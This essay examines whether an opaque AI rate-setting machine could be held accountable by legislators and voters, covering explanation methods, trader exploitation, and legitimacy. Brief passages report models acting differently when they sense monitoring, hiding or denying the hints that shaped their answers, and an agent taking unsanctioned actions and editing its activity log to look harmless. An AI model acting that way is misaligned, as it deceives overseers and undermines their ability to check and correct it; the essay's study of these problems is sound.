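A committee also partly chooses how much it reveals. AP's *Warsh's gamble* (June 2026) reported that Warsh sharply cut the Fed's post-meeting statement at his first meeting as chair and dropped its guidance about future rates. According to NDTV Profit's *US Fed To Reduce Rate-Setting Meetings From 2027, Eyes Price Stability*, the committee will devote one meeting in 2027 to strategy, with no vote on the rate and no policy statement expected. Such a meeting could influence many later votes.

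### Rerunning a machine, questioning a person

Overseers can change one input to a machine and run it again, which they cannot do with a committee. They can find out in seconds what rate the machine would have set with unemployment at 5 per cent. Kazinnik and Sinclair did this when they added a president's demand to their simulated FOMC and saw the rate change. Nobody can rerun the real meeting of September 2026 to see what the committee would have decided without the president's threat to stop trade.

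To reproduce a model's decision by rerunning it, engineers must keep the exact version of the model, its inputs and its settings, and its output must be repeatable. Even then, a language model may not reproduce the original decision if the rerun looks like a test. Brunnermeier cites controlled experiments in which some models behaved differently when they received cues that someone was monitoring them. The researchers designed those experiments to provoke the behaviour, so the results don't show how common it is.

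A legislator can cross-examine a human official by asking follow-up questions, comparing the answers with last year's, and calling a colleague who disagrees. The official is also committed by those answers. If further rate rises push up unemployment, members of Congress can remind Warsh of his October remark about not throwing people out of work, and he has a reputation to lose. A language model can produce an equally reassuring sentence, but that sentence doesn't constrain its next output unless engineers build in a constraint.

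To find out whether a president's demand affected the rate, rerunning the machine without the demand gives better evidence than anyone's testimony, since people are poor witnesses to their own motives. A rerun can also show how the machine made the trade-off between a higher risk of unemployment and inflation one point lower, but not whether anyone should accept it. Somebody has to defend that choice and keep to the defence later. Rate setting always involves such a choice, so losing a person who can be held to their words matters more than gaining the ability to rerun the decision. Officials could adopt the machine's rate as their own and answer for it, but they would need to understand it well enough to do so honestly.

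Without an explanation of how it works, a run of good results would be much weaker evidence about a rate-setting machine than about a drug. Brunnermeier gives the example of aspirin, which went on sale in 1899. Scientists explained how it works only in 1971, and the explanation did not change how doctors prescribed it. But aspirin has stable effects, doctors could observe them in many patients, and the drug does not adapt to the people who study it. The FOMC has only eight scheduled meetings a year, its decisions take many months to affect prices, and firms and investors change their behaviour once they know how it decides.

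### Dividing the credit between inflation and unemployment

An after-the-fact explanation uses a separate method to account for a model's output after the model has produced it. One popular method uses Shapley values, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide a group's winnings fairly among its members. When applied to a model, the method divides the change in the output among the inputs.

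Suppose a model gives a policy rate of 3.0 per cent with last month's figures, which serve as the baseline. New figures then show higher inflation and higher unemployment. With only the inflation figure updated, the model gives 4.0 per cent. With only the unemployment figure updated, it gives 2.75 per cent. With both updated, it gives 3.5 per cent. The two figures together have raised the rate by half a point, and the method has to assign part of that change to each.

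The answer depends on which figure goes in first. Inflation adds 1.0 point if it goes in before unemployment and 0.75 if it goes in after. A Shapley value is the average over all possible orders:

inflation: ½ × (4.0 − 3.0) + ½ × (3.5 − 2.75) = +0.875

unemployment: ½ × (2.75 − 3.0) + ½ × (3.5 − 4.0) = −0.375

The credits add up to the half-point rise. A governor could correctly tell a parliamentary committee that inflation raised the rate by 0.875 points and unemployment lowered it by 0.375.

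But a different model can produce the same explanation. In the table, model A is the one above and model B is an alternative.

| Figures used | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Last month's (baseline) | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| New inflation only | 4.0 | 3.875 |
| New unemployment only | 2.75 | 2.625 |
| Both | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Credit to inflation | +0.875 | +0.875 |
| Credit to unemployment | −0.375 | −0.375 |

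In model B, the rise in unemployment lowers the rate by 0.375 points whatever the level of inflation. In model A, it lowers the rate by 0.25 points when inflation is at its old level and by 0.5 points when inflation is high. A legislator who wants to know how the bank would treat the unemployed in an ordinary recession needs to know which model it uses, but can't learn this from the Shapley values, because they average model A's two effects and so show a cut of 0.375 points for both models.

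The explanation also depends on the choice of baseline. If the comparison starts from the new inflation figure, the baseline is 4.0 per cent and the whole change is a half-point cut due to unemployment. Both accounts describe the same decision, so a bank could choose the baseline that makes it look tough on inflation or kind to the unemployed.

The number of calculations also grows quickly with the number of inputs. Two inputs give four combinations to run, while the 60 in the ECB's inflation model give 2⁶⁰, more than a billion billion. For most models, software therefore estimates the values from a sample of combinations, although exact shortcuts exist for decision trees. Some combinations may also be economically absurd, such as a deep slump with record hiring, and the model's output for them may mean little.

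Even perfectly calculated Shapley values don't explain why a model makes a particular trade-off. When inflation was high, unemployment lowered model A's rate by half a point, but it could have lowered it by a quarter of a point or a full point. The reason lies somewhere in the training data or in the loss function the designers chose, and the Shapley values show only its effect. They are useful for finding surprises, such as a large contribution from an input that should not matter, but they do little to justify the rate.

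### What a language model writes about its reasons

A language model can explain its answer in plain English, including in a step-by-step chain of thought written before the answer. This looks much more like a central banker's explanation. But it is also more output from the same model, as Brunnermeier stresses, and it is not guaranteed to describe the computation that produced the answer.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic tested whether models' written reasoning reveals what influenced their answers. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a note that a professor favoured answer C. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had evidently influenced it, and the researchers checked whether the written reasoning mentioned the hint. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned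 it 25 per cent of the time on average, and the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 39 per cent. The other explanations left out something that had helped to determine the answer.

In *Reasoning Models Will Blatantly Lie About Their Reasoning* (2026), William Walden went further and found that models would deny relying on such hints even when he asked about unusual content in the question, and even when the instructions allowed them to use it. Nobody called Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers liars for their false denials, and "lie" may be the wrong word here too, since the experiment shows that the models' statements were false but doesn't show a motive.

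The evidence is more encouraging for difficult tasks. A hint that gives away the answer takes no work to use, so a model can use it without writing anything down. In 2025 METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, repeated the experiment with hints that took several steps of reasoning to use. The written reasoning then nearly always showed that the models had used the hint. So a chain of thought is more trustworthy when the model could not have reached the answer without it.

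Political pressure on a rate-setting model is likely to resemble the easy hints, because a model can detect that the president wants a cut without a long calculation. If that demand influenced the model, as happened with the simulated FOMC, it could still write an accurate page about slowing wage growth that never mentions the president. Overseers who read only that page would miss the influence, but they could detect it by rerunning the model without the president's demand.

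Overseers also have to ask who controls a model's records. In August 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute reported on tests in which AI agents took unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. According to Brunnermeier, in the most serious case Anthropic's Mythos 5 edited the record of its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The institute had switched off the developer's cyber safeguards for these tests, and a cyber exercise is very different from a rate decision, but the case is a reason to keep a model's reasoning in a file that the model cannot change.

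### Models that people can read from the start

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin would avoid most of these problems by not using black boxes for important decisions. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), she argues that an explanation that matched the black box in every case could replace it. Any other explanation is wrong in some cases, and the person relying on it usually cannot tell which ones.

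For data in which each column already means something, such as age or income, Rudin rejects the usual objection that readable models are less accurate. One of her examples is COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use to assess the risk that a defendant will reoffend. On data from a Florida county, a rule of three short conditions, based on age, sex and number of past offences, predicted new arrests about as well as COMPAS. The rule may still be unfair, but a defendant can check that the court has the right age and number of offences, and can argue that sex should not count.

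A readable version of model A would take two sentences. *The rate starts at 3 per cent and goes up by one point if inflation has risen. It goes down by a quarter-point if unemployment has risen, or by half a point if inflation has risen too.* This version shows the interaction that the Shapley values averaged away. It doesn't justify the half-point, but a legislator can see that number and propose a different one.

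Economic data seem to suit Rudin's case. The variables have meanings, and the 218 FOMC meetings between 2000 and mid-2026 are far too few to estimate 16,301 weights without strong help from other data. Her evidence is less directly relevant, though, because a court can find out whether a person was arrested again, but nobody can observe what would have happened at a different interest rate. Nobody can therefore show that a readable rate-setter is as accurate as an opaque one. Rudin's claim is also weaker for text and images, and the FOMC reads a great deal of text. One compromise is to have a complex model extract a few figures from that text and a readable rule turn them into a rate. People would still need to check the figures, but they could do so one at a time.

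### When traders read the rule as well

Traders can also read any rule that voters can read. Brunnermeier argued in a paper presented in August 2026 at Jackson Hole, the annual conference of central bankers in Wyoming, that AI could turn transparency into a weakness. He described this as an adverse scenario that central banks should prepare for, and he thinks AI's benefits to finance will probably outweigh its risks.

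Openness normally helps monetary policy, because investors who know a central bank's plans adjust long-term rates in advance. One market strategist told AP that mortgage rates might be a quarter of a percentage point higher without the Fed's guidance about future moves.

But investors can sometimes gain by forcing the central bank to act. In one form of this, which Brunnermeier calls financial dominance, the bank cuts its rate or delays a rise because it fears that doing otherwise would cause a financial crisis. Predictability makes this more likely. If a fund has $100 million of its own money and bond prices could plausibly fall by 4 per cent, it can borrow to hold $2.5 billion of bonds before such a fall would wipe it out. If a published rule convinces the fund that the bank will step in once prices have fallen by 2 per cent, it can hold $5 billion. When many funds do this, a 4 per cent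 fall costs them twice their capital, and the bank has little choice but to step in.

In Brunnermeier's scenario, AI increases traders' advantage over the central bank. Their models can learn from every speech, set of minutes and past decision, while the central bank cannot predict how those models will react to it. A rate-setting machine with public weights would be an extreme case. Being able to rerun the machine would help overseers, but it would also help traders, who could run a copy before each meeting and, if market prices were among its inputs, search for trades that would change its output.

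Brunnermeier concludes that there is a case for more opacity. Central bankers may feel they have to speak less clearly, he said, which would reverse a long move towards plain communication that many people credit with calmer markets, as the journalist Ann Saphir reported. But he limits this conclusion because AI systems can infer rules that a bank has never disclosed, just as three decisions revealed the secret formula. Deliberate vagueness would then confuse everyone except the best-equipped traders. The only ambiguity he expects to survive is "genuine randomization within announced bounds". For example, a bank might announce a rate of about 4 per cent and draw the exact figure at random from between 3.9 and 4.1. An auditor could confirm that the draw was fair, but nobody could give a borrower a reason why the rate was 4.1 rather than 4.

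He also recommends strict, blunt rules, because a finely tuned rule gives traders more details to exploit. He calls this a retreat, and he rejects complicated rules generated by the authorities' own AI, partly because the public could not follow them. His view on the simplicity of rules is close to Rudin's. So although his paper argues against some transparency, it does not support a secret and complex rate-setting machine.

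The argument is theoretical, and Rajan questions one of its premises. He notes that central banks will have AI too, so traders and central bankers may both be using it. Brunnermeier answers that traders would still have an edge, but he doesn't measure it. He cites Kazinnik and Sinclair's simulation as a tool that could help traders predict the FOMC, but its advance forecasts failed. The simulation used GPT-4o, which is far weaker than current models, so the failure is only mild evidence against him.

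### Publishing later

A central bank could try to protect itself by disclosing the machine's workings after a delay, as the Fed does with its transcripts. Delay works better for information that soon goes out of date. Officials' March comments on that month's wage figures are of little use to a trader once newer figures arrive, whereas a decision rule stays useful for as long as the bank follows it. Releasing five-year-old weights would be fairly harmless if engineers had since built a new model from scratch, but much less so if they had only updated the old one.

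Delay also harms everyone else. Over five years, a household with a variable-rate mortgage would make 60 monthly payments influenced by a rule that nobody outside the bank could examine. The 2020 transcripts show how accountability can weaken during a delay, even when the decision-makers are people who can answer questions in the meantime.

Delayed disclosure looks worse under Brunnermeier's own premises. If traders' AI can infer the rule from the bank's decisions, the delay hides it mainly from legislators and voters. The delay protects the bank only if traders' AI is weaker than he fears. Giving a few qualified overseers immediate, confidential access to the model would allow earlier scrutiny, but the public would have to trust overseers who could not say what they had seen.

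## Whether legislators and voters can hold a rate-setting machine to account

Overseers who study a rate-setting machine also need a way to act on what they find. The Dutch public administration scholar Mark Bovens divides accountability into information, debate and consequences. The decision-maker informs a forum such as a parliamentary committee, answers its questions and may be penalised if the forum judges against it. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) matches information to central banks' minutes and press conferences, debate to their testimony to legislators, and consequences to political control over appointments.

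Suppose a legislature has given an opaque model binding authority over the policy rate. In March the model raises the rate from 4 to 4.5 per cent, although unemployment has just risen from 4 to 5 per cent. In April the central bank governor, who had no part in the decision, has to defend it before a parliamentary committee.

### What the governor can tell the committee

The governor can list the figures that went into the model and use an after-the-fact explanation to show how much of the half-point rise it attributes to each. She can also rerun the model and report that it would have set the rate at 4.75 per cent if unemployment had stayed at 4 per cent.

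Heldt and Herzog (2021), in *The Limits of Transparency*, argue that publishing data does not by itself make the European Central Bank accountable, because outsiders often cannot tell what the data mean. The people who understand a central bank best tend to share its staff's training and outlook, while more distant observers are more impartial but know less. Heldt and Herzog think laypeople have good reason to trust experts only if other competent people challenge those experts and describe alternatives.

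Human rate-setters have many expert critics, including former officials, academic economists and market analysts who have spent their careers studying how rates should be set. If a model set the rate at 4.5 per cent, these critics could still argue that it was too high, but far fewer people could tell whether the model had chosen it because of a fault. If a technology company had supplied the model, many of the people able to detect the fault would work for that company.

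### What legislators ask, and who could answer

Suppose a central bank uses a model to set interest rates, and the model raises the rate to 4.5 per cent. A member of the legislative committee asks the governor why the bank raised rates while people were losing their jobs. The governor can truthfully say that she does not know. She can also offer her own argument for the increase, perhaps that wages are rising too fast, while admitting that this may not be why the model produced that rate. Her argument could start a useful debate about policy, but refuting it would not change the rate, because the decision never depended on it.

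How much this matters depends on what hearings achieve now. Fraccaroli, Giovannini and colleagues (2023) used text analysis software, which sorts a transcript's words by topic and tone, to study hearings of the Bank of England, the ECB and the Fed between 1999 and 2019. They found that each bank's objectives strongly influenced what the hearings were about, and that the tone became more negative as inflation moved further from the bank's aim. They conclude that parliamentary scrutiny serves its purpose, but note that topics and tone reacted more when inflation was too high than when it was too low.

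This is good evidence that legislators in London, Brussels and Washington pay attention to the right subject, but weaker evidence that hearings change anything, since even an angry hearing could have no effect on the next rate decision. The political scientist Cheryl Schonhardt-Bailey, who has studied monetary policy hearings in Britain and the US, found that the quality of the discussion varies considerably, and that often the two sides don't fully respond to and learn from each other. The debate that a machine would replace is therefore already fairly modest.

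Some of this scrutiny would survive, because legislators need only the inflation figures to notice a miss and complain about it. But the complaints would matter only if somebody changed the model in response, and those changes could do harm because the complaints are lopsided. Suppose the target is 2 per cent and engineers retrain the model after every bad hearing. If the hearings go badly mainly when inflation is too high, the engineers will gradually teach the model to treat 3 per cent inflation as worse than 1 per cent, although no legislature has voted for that. Human committees face the same lopsided pressure, but legislators can at least ask the members whether they have given in to it.

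### Checks that fail together

Rost argues that this kind of oversight works only while the gap in understanding between legislators and central bankers stays limited. Legislators know less about monetary policy, but with the help of staff economists they can see whether inflation is on target, judge whether the testimony makes sense, and choose different people when terms end. A weakness in one of these checks need not weaken the others. For example, a central bank may reveal little about its reasoning while its head still has to answer questions and can still lose the post.

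All three checks depend on legislators being able to evaluate the bank's performance for themselves. Rost expects the checks to fail together if the gap grows so wide that legislators lose this ability. The committee would be unable to interpret the information, so it could not test the justification and would have no sound basis for imposing a penalty.

Suppose each of three checks misses a bad decision 20 per cent of the time. If they fail independently, all three will miss it 0.8 per cent of the time (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008). If they always fail together, all three will miss it 20 per cent of the time. Oversight of today's central banks probably lies between these cases, since some of the same politicians run the hearings and confirm the appointments.

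Rost is writing about a hypothetical system that far exceeds any human institution across most areas of government, so his conclusions do not apply directly to a rate-setting model. His argument is also partly true by definition, because he calls a gap "radical" once overseers can no longer evaluate the system well enough to sustain oversight. Whether a rate-setting machine would create such a gap is still an open question. Rost distinguishes reasoning that people cannot follow yet, because they lack the tools, from reasoning that they could not follow even with full access, and nobody has shown that setting interest rates well requires the second kind.

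Rost's follow-up paper, *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), shows that the design of the overseeing institution matters too. It rates six existing arrangements for overseeing AI. Rost calls accountability "strained" for COMPAS and similar sentencing scores, because their makers keep them secret and no rule requires an audit. He calls it "strong" for AI in medical devices, although these are somewhat more sophisticated. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews evidence before a device goes on sale, collects reports of harm and can withdraw its approval. The ratings are one person's judgement, and Rost acknowledges that six cases are not enough to separate the effect of the gap from the effect of good institutions.

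A legislature could claim similar powers over a rate-setting machine, but it would have much less evidence to work with. About three-quarters of the AI devices that the FDA has authorised are for radiology, where reviewers can check a program against scans with known diagnoses. Legislators would have no comparable set of correct interest rates to check the machine against.

### Nobody to dismiss

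Danielsson, in *When artificial intelligence becomes a central banker*, a column first published in 2023, points out that people can question human decision-makers beforehand about hypothetical situations and make them justify their answers. Those who then do badly may have to testify to a Senate committee, and they can lose their jobs, reputations or even freedom. None of this works on a machine, which he writes "will not care" if people hold it to account.

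His point about hypothetical situations is weaker than his point about punishment. Engineers can run a model through thousands of such situations, and the results may be a better guide than a nominee's promises, provided the model does not behave differently when tested. His point about punishment is correct, but a model does not need to fear dismissal to process data carefully. If it does badly, engineers can retrain it or switch it off, which is easier than removing an official in the middle of a fourteen-year term. But the public loses a person with something at stake. A governor who expects a hostile committee in April has a reason to ask in March whether the model is working properly.

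Even when a machine sets interest rates, the people who adopted it can still lose their jobs. This is a convincing answer to concerns about accountability if the central bank governor chose the model last year against her staff's advice. A hospital director who bought scanners that engineers had called faulty would be similarly responsible.

Suppose a central bank governor takes office after the legislature has adopted a rate-setting model, and the law obliges her to publish whatever rate it sets. In March the model raises the rate. She sees the figure an hour before everyone else, and her staff cannot work out the reason for the increase. Earlier tests had given no warning. By autumn unemployment is 7 per cent. An audit then finds that the model had misread a change in how statisticians count the unemployed. The governor could neither foresee the error nor check for it, so dismissing her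 would punish her for something outside her control.

The philosopher Andreas Matthias named this problem the responsibility gap in 2004. People are normally responsible for an outcome only if they had enough knowledge and control. Matthias argued that the makers and users of a machine that learns may have too little of either, so nobody can fairly be blamed for what it does.

The gap is narrower than it first looks. The governor can answer for her own conduct, including whether she told the legislature that she could not check the model and whether she asked for its suspension. Whoever gave binding authority to a system that nobody could check can also answer for that decision. They could not have predicted this particular error, but they could have predicted that some error would go unnoticed. Courts similarly hold drunk drivers responsible for setting off, even though they could no longer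 steer properly when they crashed.

In this example, however, the legislature made that decision. The committee questioning the governor is part of the legislature, which is most at fault and which only voters can punish. Many of the members who passed the law may have retired by the time voters do so.

A legislature could also require the governor to resign after any large miss, whoever caused it. This would give her a strong reason to complain loudly about a machine she could not check. But she could lose her job through bad luck, and her successor would learn nothing about how to avoid losing it too, so careful people might decline the post.

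Even if people still vote on every rate, it can be unclear who is responsible for the decision. Mustacchi (2026), in *When central banks use AI, who is accountable?*, argues that responsibility can spread across models, technical teams and policymakers once AI shapes the evidence behind a decision. Everyone still knows who voted, but it becomes hard to say whose judgement the decision reflects. She wants central banks to be able to reconstruct what a system produced, who reviewed it, whether anyone questioned or overrode it, and who took responsibility for using it. With that record, a legislative committee could tell whether a governor ignored a warning or never received it.

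Experiments give mixed evidence on whether decision-makers can escape blame by relying on machines. In a laboratory study by Feier, Gogoll and Uhl, decision-makers avoided punishment more easily by delegating to a machine than by delegating to another person. Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy ran two survey experiments on three representative American samples about judges who received advice from an algorithm. They found no support for the shifts in blame they had expected, whether or not the judge agreed with the advice.

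These results may be compatible. People in the first study gave the decision away, while the judges in the second kept it. Perhaps blame shifts to the machine only when its decision is binding. If so, a machine would shield officials from blame if it had full authority, but not if it only made recommendations. Neither study tested this explanation, and neither was about central banks.

### How hard it is to remove a person

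Human rate-setters are harder to dismiss than Danielsson's comparison suggests. The president can remove a Fed governor before the end of her term only "for cause". No president tried to remove one until August 2025, when Donald Trump told Lisa Cook that she was dismissed, citing allegations that she had committed mortgage fraud before she joined the Fed. Cook denied the allegations and sued.

The Supreme Court ruled in Cook's favour on 29 June 2026, by five votes to four. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026), the Court held that judges can review a president's reasons for removing a governor. The president must also give the governor notice and a chance to answer the charges, though perhaps only in writing. The government had argued that "cause" covers any concern about a governor's conduct, ability, fitness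 or competence. The Court found this too lenient and Cook's narrower definition too strict. It asked for a "substantial threshold" that depends partly on how serious the misconduct is and how closely it relates to the governor's duties. It did not decide whether the allegations are true, or whether they would be sufficient cause.

On the same day, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Court upheld Trump's power to dismiss the heads of other independent agencies at will. Sherman's Associated Press report, *Supreme Court says Fed's Lisa Cook can keep her job for now*, described the Fed as the one important exception.

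Cook is still a governor more than fifteen months after the president first tried to dismiss her. In October he set up a committee to investigate her and scheduled a closed four-hour hearing at the White House for 5 November, according to The Straits Times' *Trump renews bid to fire Fed’s Cook with fresh White House inquiry*. Talking Points Memo's *Fed Governor Lisa Cook Won’t Attend ‘Unfair Hearing’ in Surreal, SCOTUS-Caused Performance* (2026) reports that the hearing is now due on 14 December. Her lawyer says she has no legal obligation to appear and will not take part unless the process changes, according to CBS News' *Fed's Lisa Cook won't participate in White House hearing without changes*.

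The case against Lisa Cook is officially about mortgage applications, but Trump also accuses the Fed of refusing for political reasons to lower interest rates, and removing her would give him another seat to fill. The Justice Department opened a criminal investigation of Jerome Powell over the cost of renovating Fed buildings while he was chair. It dropped the inquiry after a Republican senator threatened to block Trump's nominee to succeed Powell, according to WDIY's *Supreme Court says Fed's Lisa Cook can stay in her job for now* (2026). A power to punish officials for misconduct can thus also be used to pressure them over rates.

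For an unpopular rate decision, a Federal Reserve governor mainly risks her reputation and her chance of another term. A machine risks neither, but the difference between them would be larger if governors could be fired for their rate decisions. Under the ruling, Cook was entitled to notice and a hearing because she holds an office with a fixed term. Software would lack that protection, and the danger is that whoever controls it could replace it overnight without giving a reason.

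The machine could be shielded from the president only by protecting the people in charge of it. If the Fed's board controlled the machine, *Trump v. Cook* would indirectly provide that shield. If Congress gave control to a new technical agency, *Trump v. Slaughter* suggests that the president could probably dismiss the agency's head at will. The White House could then influence the interest rate more easily than it can now.

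### Judging the machine by its results

Legislators who cannot follow the machine's reasoning could instead judge the machine by what happens to inflation. The philosopher Joseph Raz's theory of authority would support this. He holds that an authority is legitimate when obeying it helps people act on reasons they already have. They need not understand how it reaches its decisions, but they must be able to assess its record. Rost considers this the most promising route to legitimacy for AI in government, but warns that a very capable system could influence the figures people use to judge it.

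A more ordinary difficulty is that results take a very long time to tell a good system from a bad one. Suppose a good system keeps inflation near its target in 70 per cent of years and a bad one in 55 per cent. The legislature will accept a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm, which here means condemning a good system. It also wants 80 per cent power, meaning an 80 per cent chance of catching a bad system. If each year's result is independent of the others, the number of years it needs is approximately

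n = [z₁√(p(1 − p)) + z₂√(q(1 − q))]² / (p − q)².

Here p is 0.70 and q is 0.55. The value of z₁ is 1.645, because 5 per cent of a bell curve lies more than 1.645 standard deviations below its centre. The value of z₂ is 0.842, which does the same for the 20 per cent of bad systems that the legislature is willing to miss. With these numbers,

n = (1.645 × 0.458 + 0.842 × 0.497)² / 0.15² = 1.375 / 0.0225 ≈ 61.

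Over 61 years, a good system would be near the target in about 43 years on average, and a bad one in about 34. The legislature would condemn any system that was near the target in 36 years or fewer. If a machine were adopted in 2027, the legislature would reach its verdict in 2088.

Ten years of results are weak evidence of whether a rate-setting system is good or bad. A good system is near the target in seven of the ten years on average, but a bad one has a 27 per cent chance of matching or beating that. A good system also has a 15 per cent chance of being near the target in five years or fewer.

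Even 61 years is too optimistic, because one year's inflation affects the next. A single jump in energy prices can keep inflation off target for two or three years. If the correlation between one year's result and the next is 0.5, and it halves with each further year, the legislature needs three times as much data, or about 183 years. Engineers would also have updated the machine many times by then, and the record of old versions is uncertain evidence about the current one.

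The legislature could judge the system sooner by measuring the size of each miss, because counting years on target treats a miss of 1.1 percentage points like a miss of 5. If "near the target" means within one point and misses follow a bell curve centred on the target, the standard deviation of the misses is 0.96 points for the good system and 1.32 for the bad one. Using a test based on the average squared miss, the legislature could then tell the two apart in about 30 independent years, with the same error rates as before.

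The legislature could also subtract the part of each miss that no rate-setter could have prevented, such as the immediate effect of higher oil prices. If this part accounts for half of the good system's average squared miss, and for the same amount of the bad system's, the wait falls to about 12 years. But somebody has to use a model of the economy to estimate how much of a miss was unavoidable, and the central bank has an interest in making that share look large. When the governor of the Bank of England attributed most of an overshoot to motor fuel in April 2026, outside economists could check his arithmetic. Doing the same for the machine would again require people who understand it.

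If the machine had to publish forecasts of inflation and unemployment each quarter, anyone could compare them with the outcomes, as ECB staff have done with their inflation model. A run of bad forecasts could expose a broken model within a few years, though even accurate forecasts would not show that the machine was setting the right rate.

None of the inflation measures includes the economic harm done by keeping inflation on target. A machine that held inflation at 2 per cent by causing a recession every few years would do well on all of them. The legislature could add unemployment to the score, but it would first have to decide how much weight to give it.

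A Fed chair's four-year term is far too short for legislators to separate skill from luck by looking at inflation. But they can also ask the chair for reasons and spot a bad one within an afternoon. They can't do this with an opaque machine, so they have to judge it by its results alone, which takes decades.

### Voters who would prefer the machine

Voters cannot question a central bank at a hearing. They can only reward or punish the politicians who appoint its officials and write its mandate, and they judge those politicians on many other matters too. Public support for letting a machine set the rate might still seem to make up for weak oversight, since it could amount to consent.

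In the summer of 2024, DiGiuseppe, Paula and Rommel asked roughly 2,500 people in the US whether they would support having AI set the Fed's interest rate (*Ad Machina*, 2025). Donald Trump, a Republican, had first appointed Jerome Powell, the Fed chair at the time, and Joe Biden, a Democrat, had reappointed him, so the researchers could truthfully link Powell to either party. Support for AI was higher among respondents who were told that a president from the other party had appointed Powell than among those told that a president from their own party had.

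The researchers report that the change in perception raised support for having AI set rates by over 45 per cent. This is an estimate for compliers, the people whose view of Powell changed because of what they read, not the share of Americans who want AI to set rates. Suppose the information raised average support by 6 points but changed the view of only 40 per cent of respondents. If it worked only through that change, the effect on those people would be 6 / 0.4 = 15 points. In a conference version of the study, DiGiuseppe, Rommel and Kern put the effect of believing that the chair belonged to the other side at 35 per cent of a standard deviation. If attitudes follow a bell curve, that would move a person from the middle of the range to above about 64 per cent of the others.

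The researchers had expected this result because people in a polarised country may see AI as less partisan than an official from the other side. That expectation is reasonable but could be wrong, since the language models in Kazinnik and Sinclair's simulation lowered their preferred rate when told that the president wanted a cut.

Informed consent requires people to know roughly what they are agreeing to, including what could go wrong and whether they can change their minds. The experiment changed only what people believed about Powell's appointment. It gave them no new information about how a machine would weigh unemployment against inflation, who would control it, or how anyone could switch it off. If learning which president appointed an official can change their answer, part of their support for the machine reflects distrust of that official rather than approval of the machine.

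Few people could describe how the Fed makes decisions, so it would be unfair to require every voter's informed consent before adopting a machine to set rates. The Fed's democratic authority comes from a law that elected representatives passed and can amend, after a debate in which opponents could point out the risks. A machine could get its authority the same way. A survey cannot replace that debate, because respondents answer on the spot and nobody has to defend the proposal to them.

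Support that depends on who is in office can also disappear much faster than the law it helped to pass. A Republican who favoured the machine in 2024 because Biden had reappointed Powell lost that reason in May 2026, when Trump's choice, Kevin Warsh, took over as Fed chair. If Congress had made the delegation binding by then, the machine would still be setting the rate on that voter's mortgage.

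## Whether citizens are owed reasons they can understand

A legislature could put an opaque machine in charge of the policy rate by passing an ordinary law after open debate, and it could repeal that law at any time. The machine would then be authorised. But a builder who loses his job after the machine raises the rate might accept that the legislature was entitled to pass the law and still think somebody owes him a reason he can understand.

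Whether the builder is right depends on what makes authority legitimate, and "legitimate" has two meanings. Moral philosophers call an authority legitimate if it has the right to make decisions for others. Sociologists call it legitimate if the people under it widely believe it has that right, and *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) uses the word in this sense. Surveys of support for a rate-setting machine measure this belief, whereas the builder's complaint is about the right itself.

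### From opacity to illegitimacy

The case for his complaint runs as follows:

1. Those who hold public power must justify it to the people subject to it.
2. A justification needs reasons that those people, or others acting for them, can assess.
3. An opaque system supplies no such reasons for its decisions.
4. So its decisions lack legitimacy.

The best-known version of this argument is in the philosopher John Danaher's *The Threat of Algocracy*. Danaher uses "algocracy" to mean a system of government in which algorithms shape how far people can take part in decisions and understand them. He adapts an argument about epistocracy, or rule by those who know best. If results are what matter, and some people are better at foreseeing them, it seems to follow that those people should rule. David Estlund objects that a government must justify its power in terms the governed can understand, and that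 those who know best may not be able to do so.

Danaher extends the argument about experts to algorithms. He says that legitimate procedures must let people participate in decisions and understand them, and that growing reliance on algorithms threatens legitimacy by reducing both. He calls this only a "threat" because he thinks legitimacy depends on results as well as procedures, so a large enough improvement in results might make up for some loss of understanding.

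His illustration is an Amazon warehouse where an algorithm puts each delivery wherever there is shelf space, so a kettle might sit beside a novel. The workers know that the system exists to save space and time, but they need the algorithm to find the kettle. Officials under a rate-setting machine could likewise know that its target was 2 per cent inflation but not how that target led to a rate of 4.5 per cent.

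Danaher argues that governments respect citizens as equals only if citizens can scrutinise the factors behind the decisions imposed on them. He thinks citizens need to know more than the general purpose but not every detail, and he leaves open how much more.

Abiri's argument concerns coercive decisions, so it may not cover interest rates. A central bank changes rates by trading and lending, without ordering anyone to do anything. But people cannot opt out of the policy rate any more than they can opt out of a tax. The philosopher Seth Lazar, whom Abiri quotes, says automated systems exercise power when they determine what people may have and what their options will be. On that account, a rate rise is clearly an exercise of power.

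### Seeing that one is treated as an equal

Abiri also cites the Swedish scholars Beckman, Hultin Rosenberg and Jebari, who reach a similar conclusion from a different argument. They start from the philosopher Thomas Christiano's idea that people have an interest in being treated as equals and in seeing that they are. People disagree about justice, make mistakes and notice their own interests more easily than other people's, so nobody should have to take equal treatment on trust. For agencies and courts, this leads to a principle of publicity. Officials must base a decision on reasons that connect it to the law and the facts of the case, and the people affected must have access to those reasons.

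One complaint about machine learning is that it judges people by statistical resemblance. Police may fine a driver because they measured her speed, but not because she owns a sports car and sports car owners often speed. This complaint hardly applies to interest rates, because a central bank sets one rate for everybody using national averages, whether a committee or a machine chooses it.

The demand for a link to the law does apply, because an agency gets its authority by serving the aims of the elected legislature. Citizens therefore need some way to check that a rate of 4.5 per cent serves those aims. They need it even more when the law leaves the aims partly open, as the Fed's mandate does, because whoever sets the rate then also decides what the law requires.

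### Justification by results

Under Raz's theory of authority, people can judge an authority by its record without understanding its reasoning. A stronger view is that a procedure's authority comes from its results alone. A sailor can sensibly trust a tide table without following the calculation behind it, and a voter might trust a rate-setting algorithm in the same way.

Danaher objects that if only results counted, a court could treat witnesses cruelly whenever cruelty made its verdicts more accurate. Those who think only results count can reply that the cruelty is itself a bad result. Danaher concedes that the border between a procedure and its outcome is vague, but his mixed view counts both, so the treatment of the witness matters either way. Because he also counts results, he thinks that a revenue agency choosing whom to audit, for example, may often do best to defer to an algorithm.

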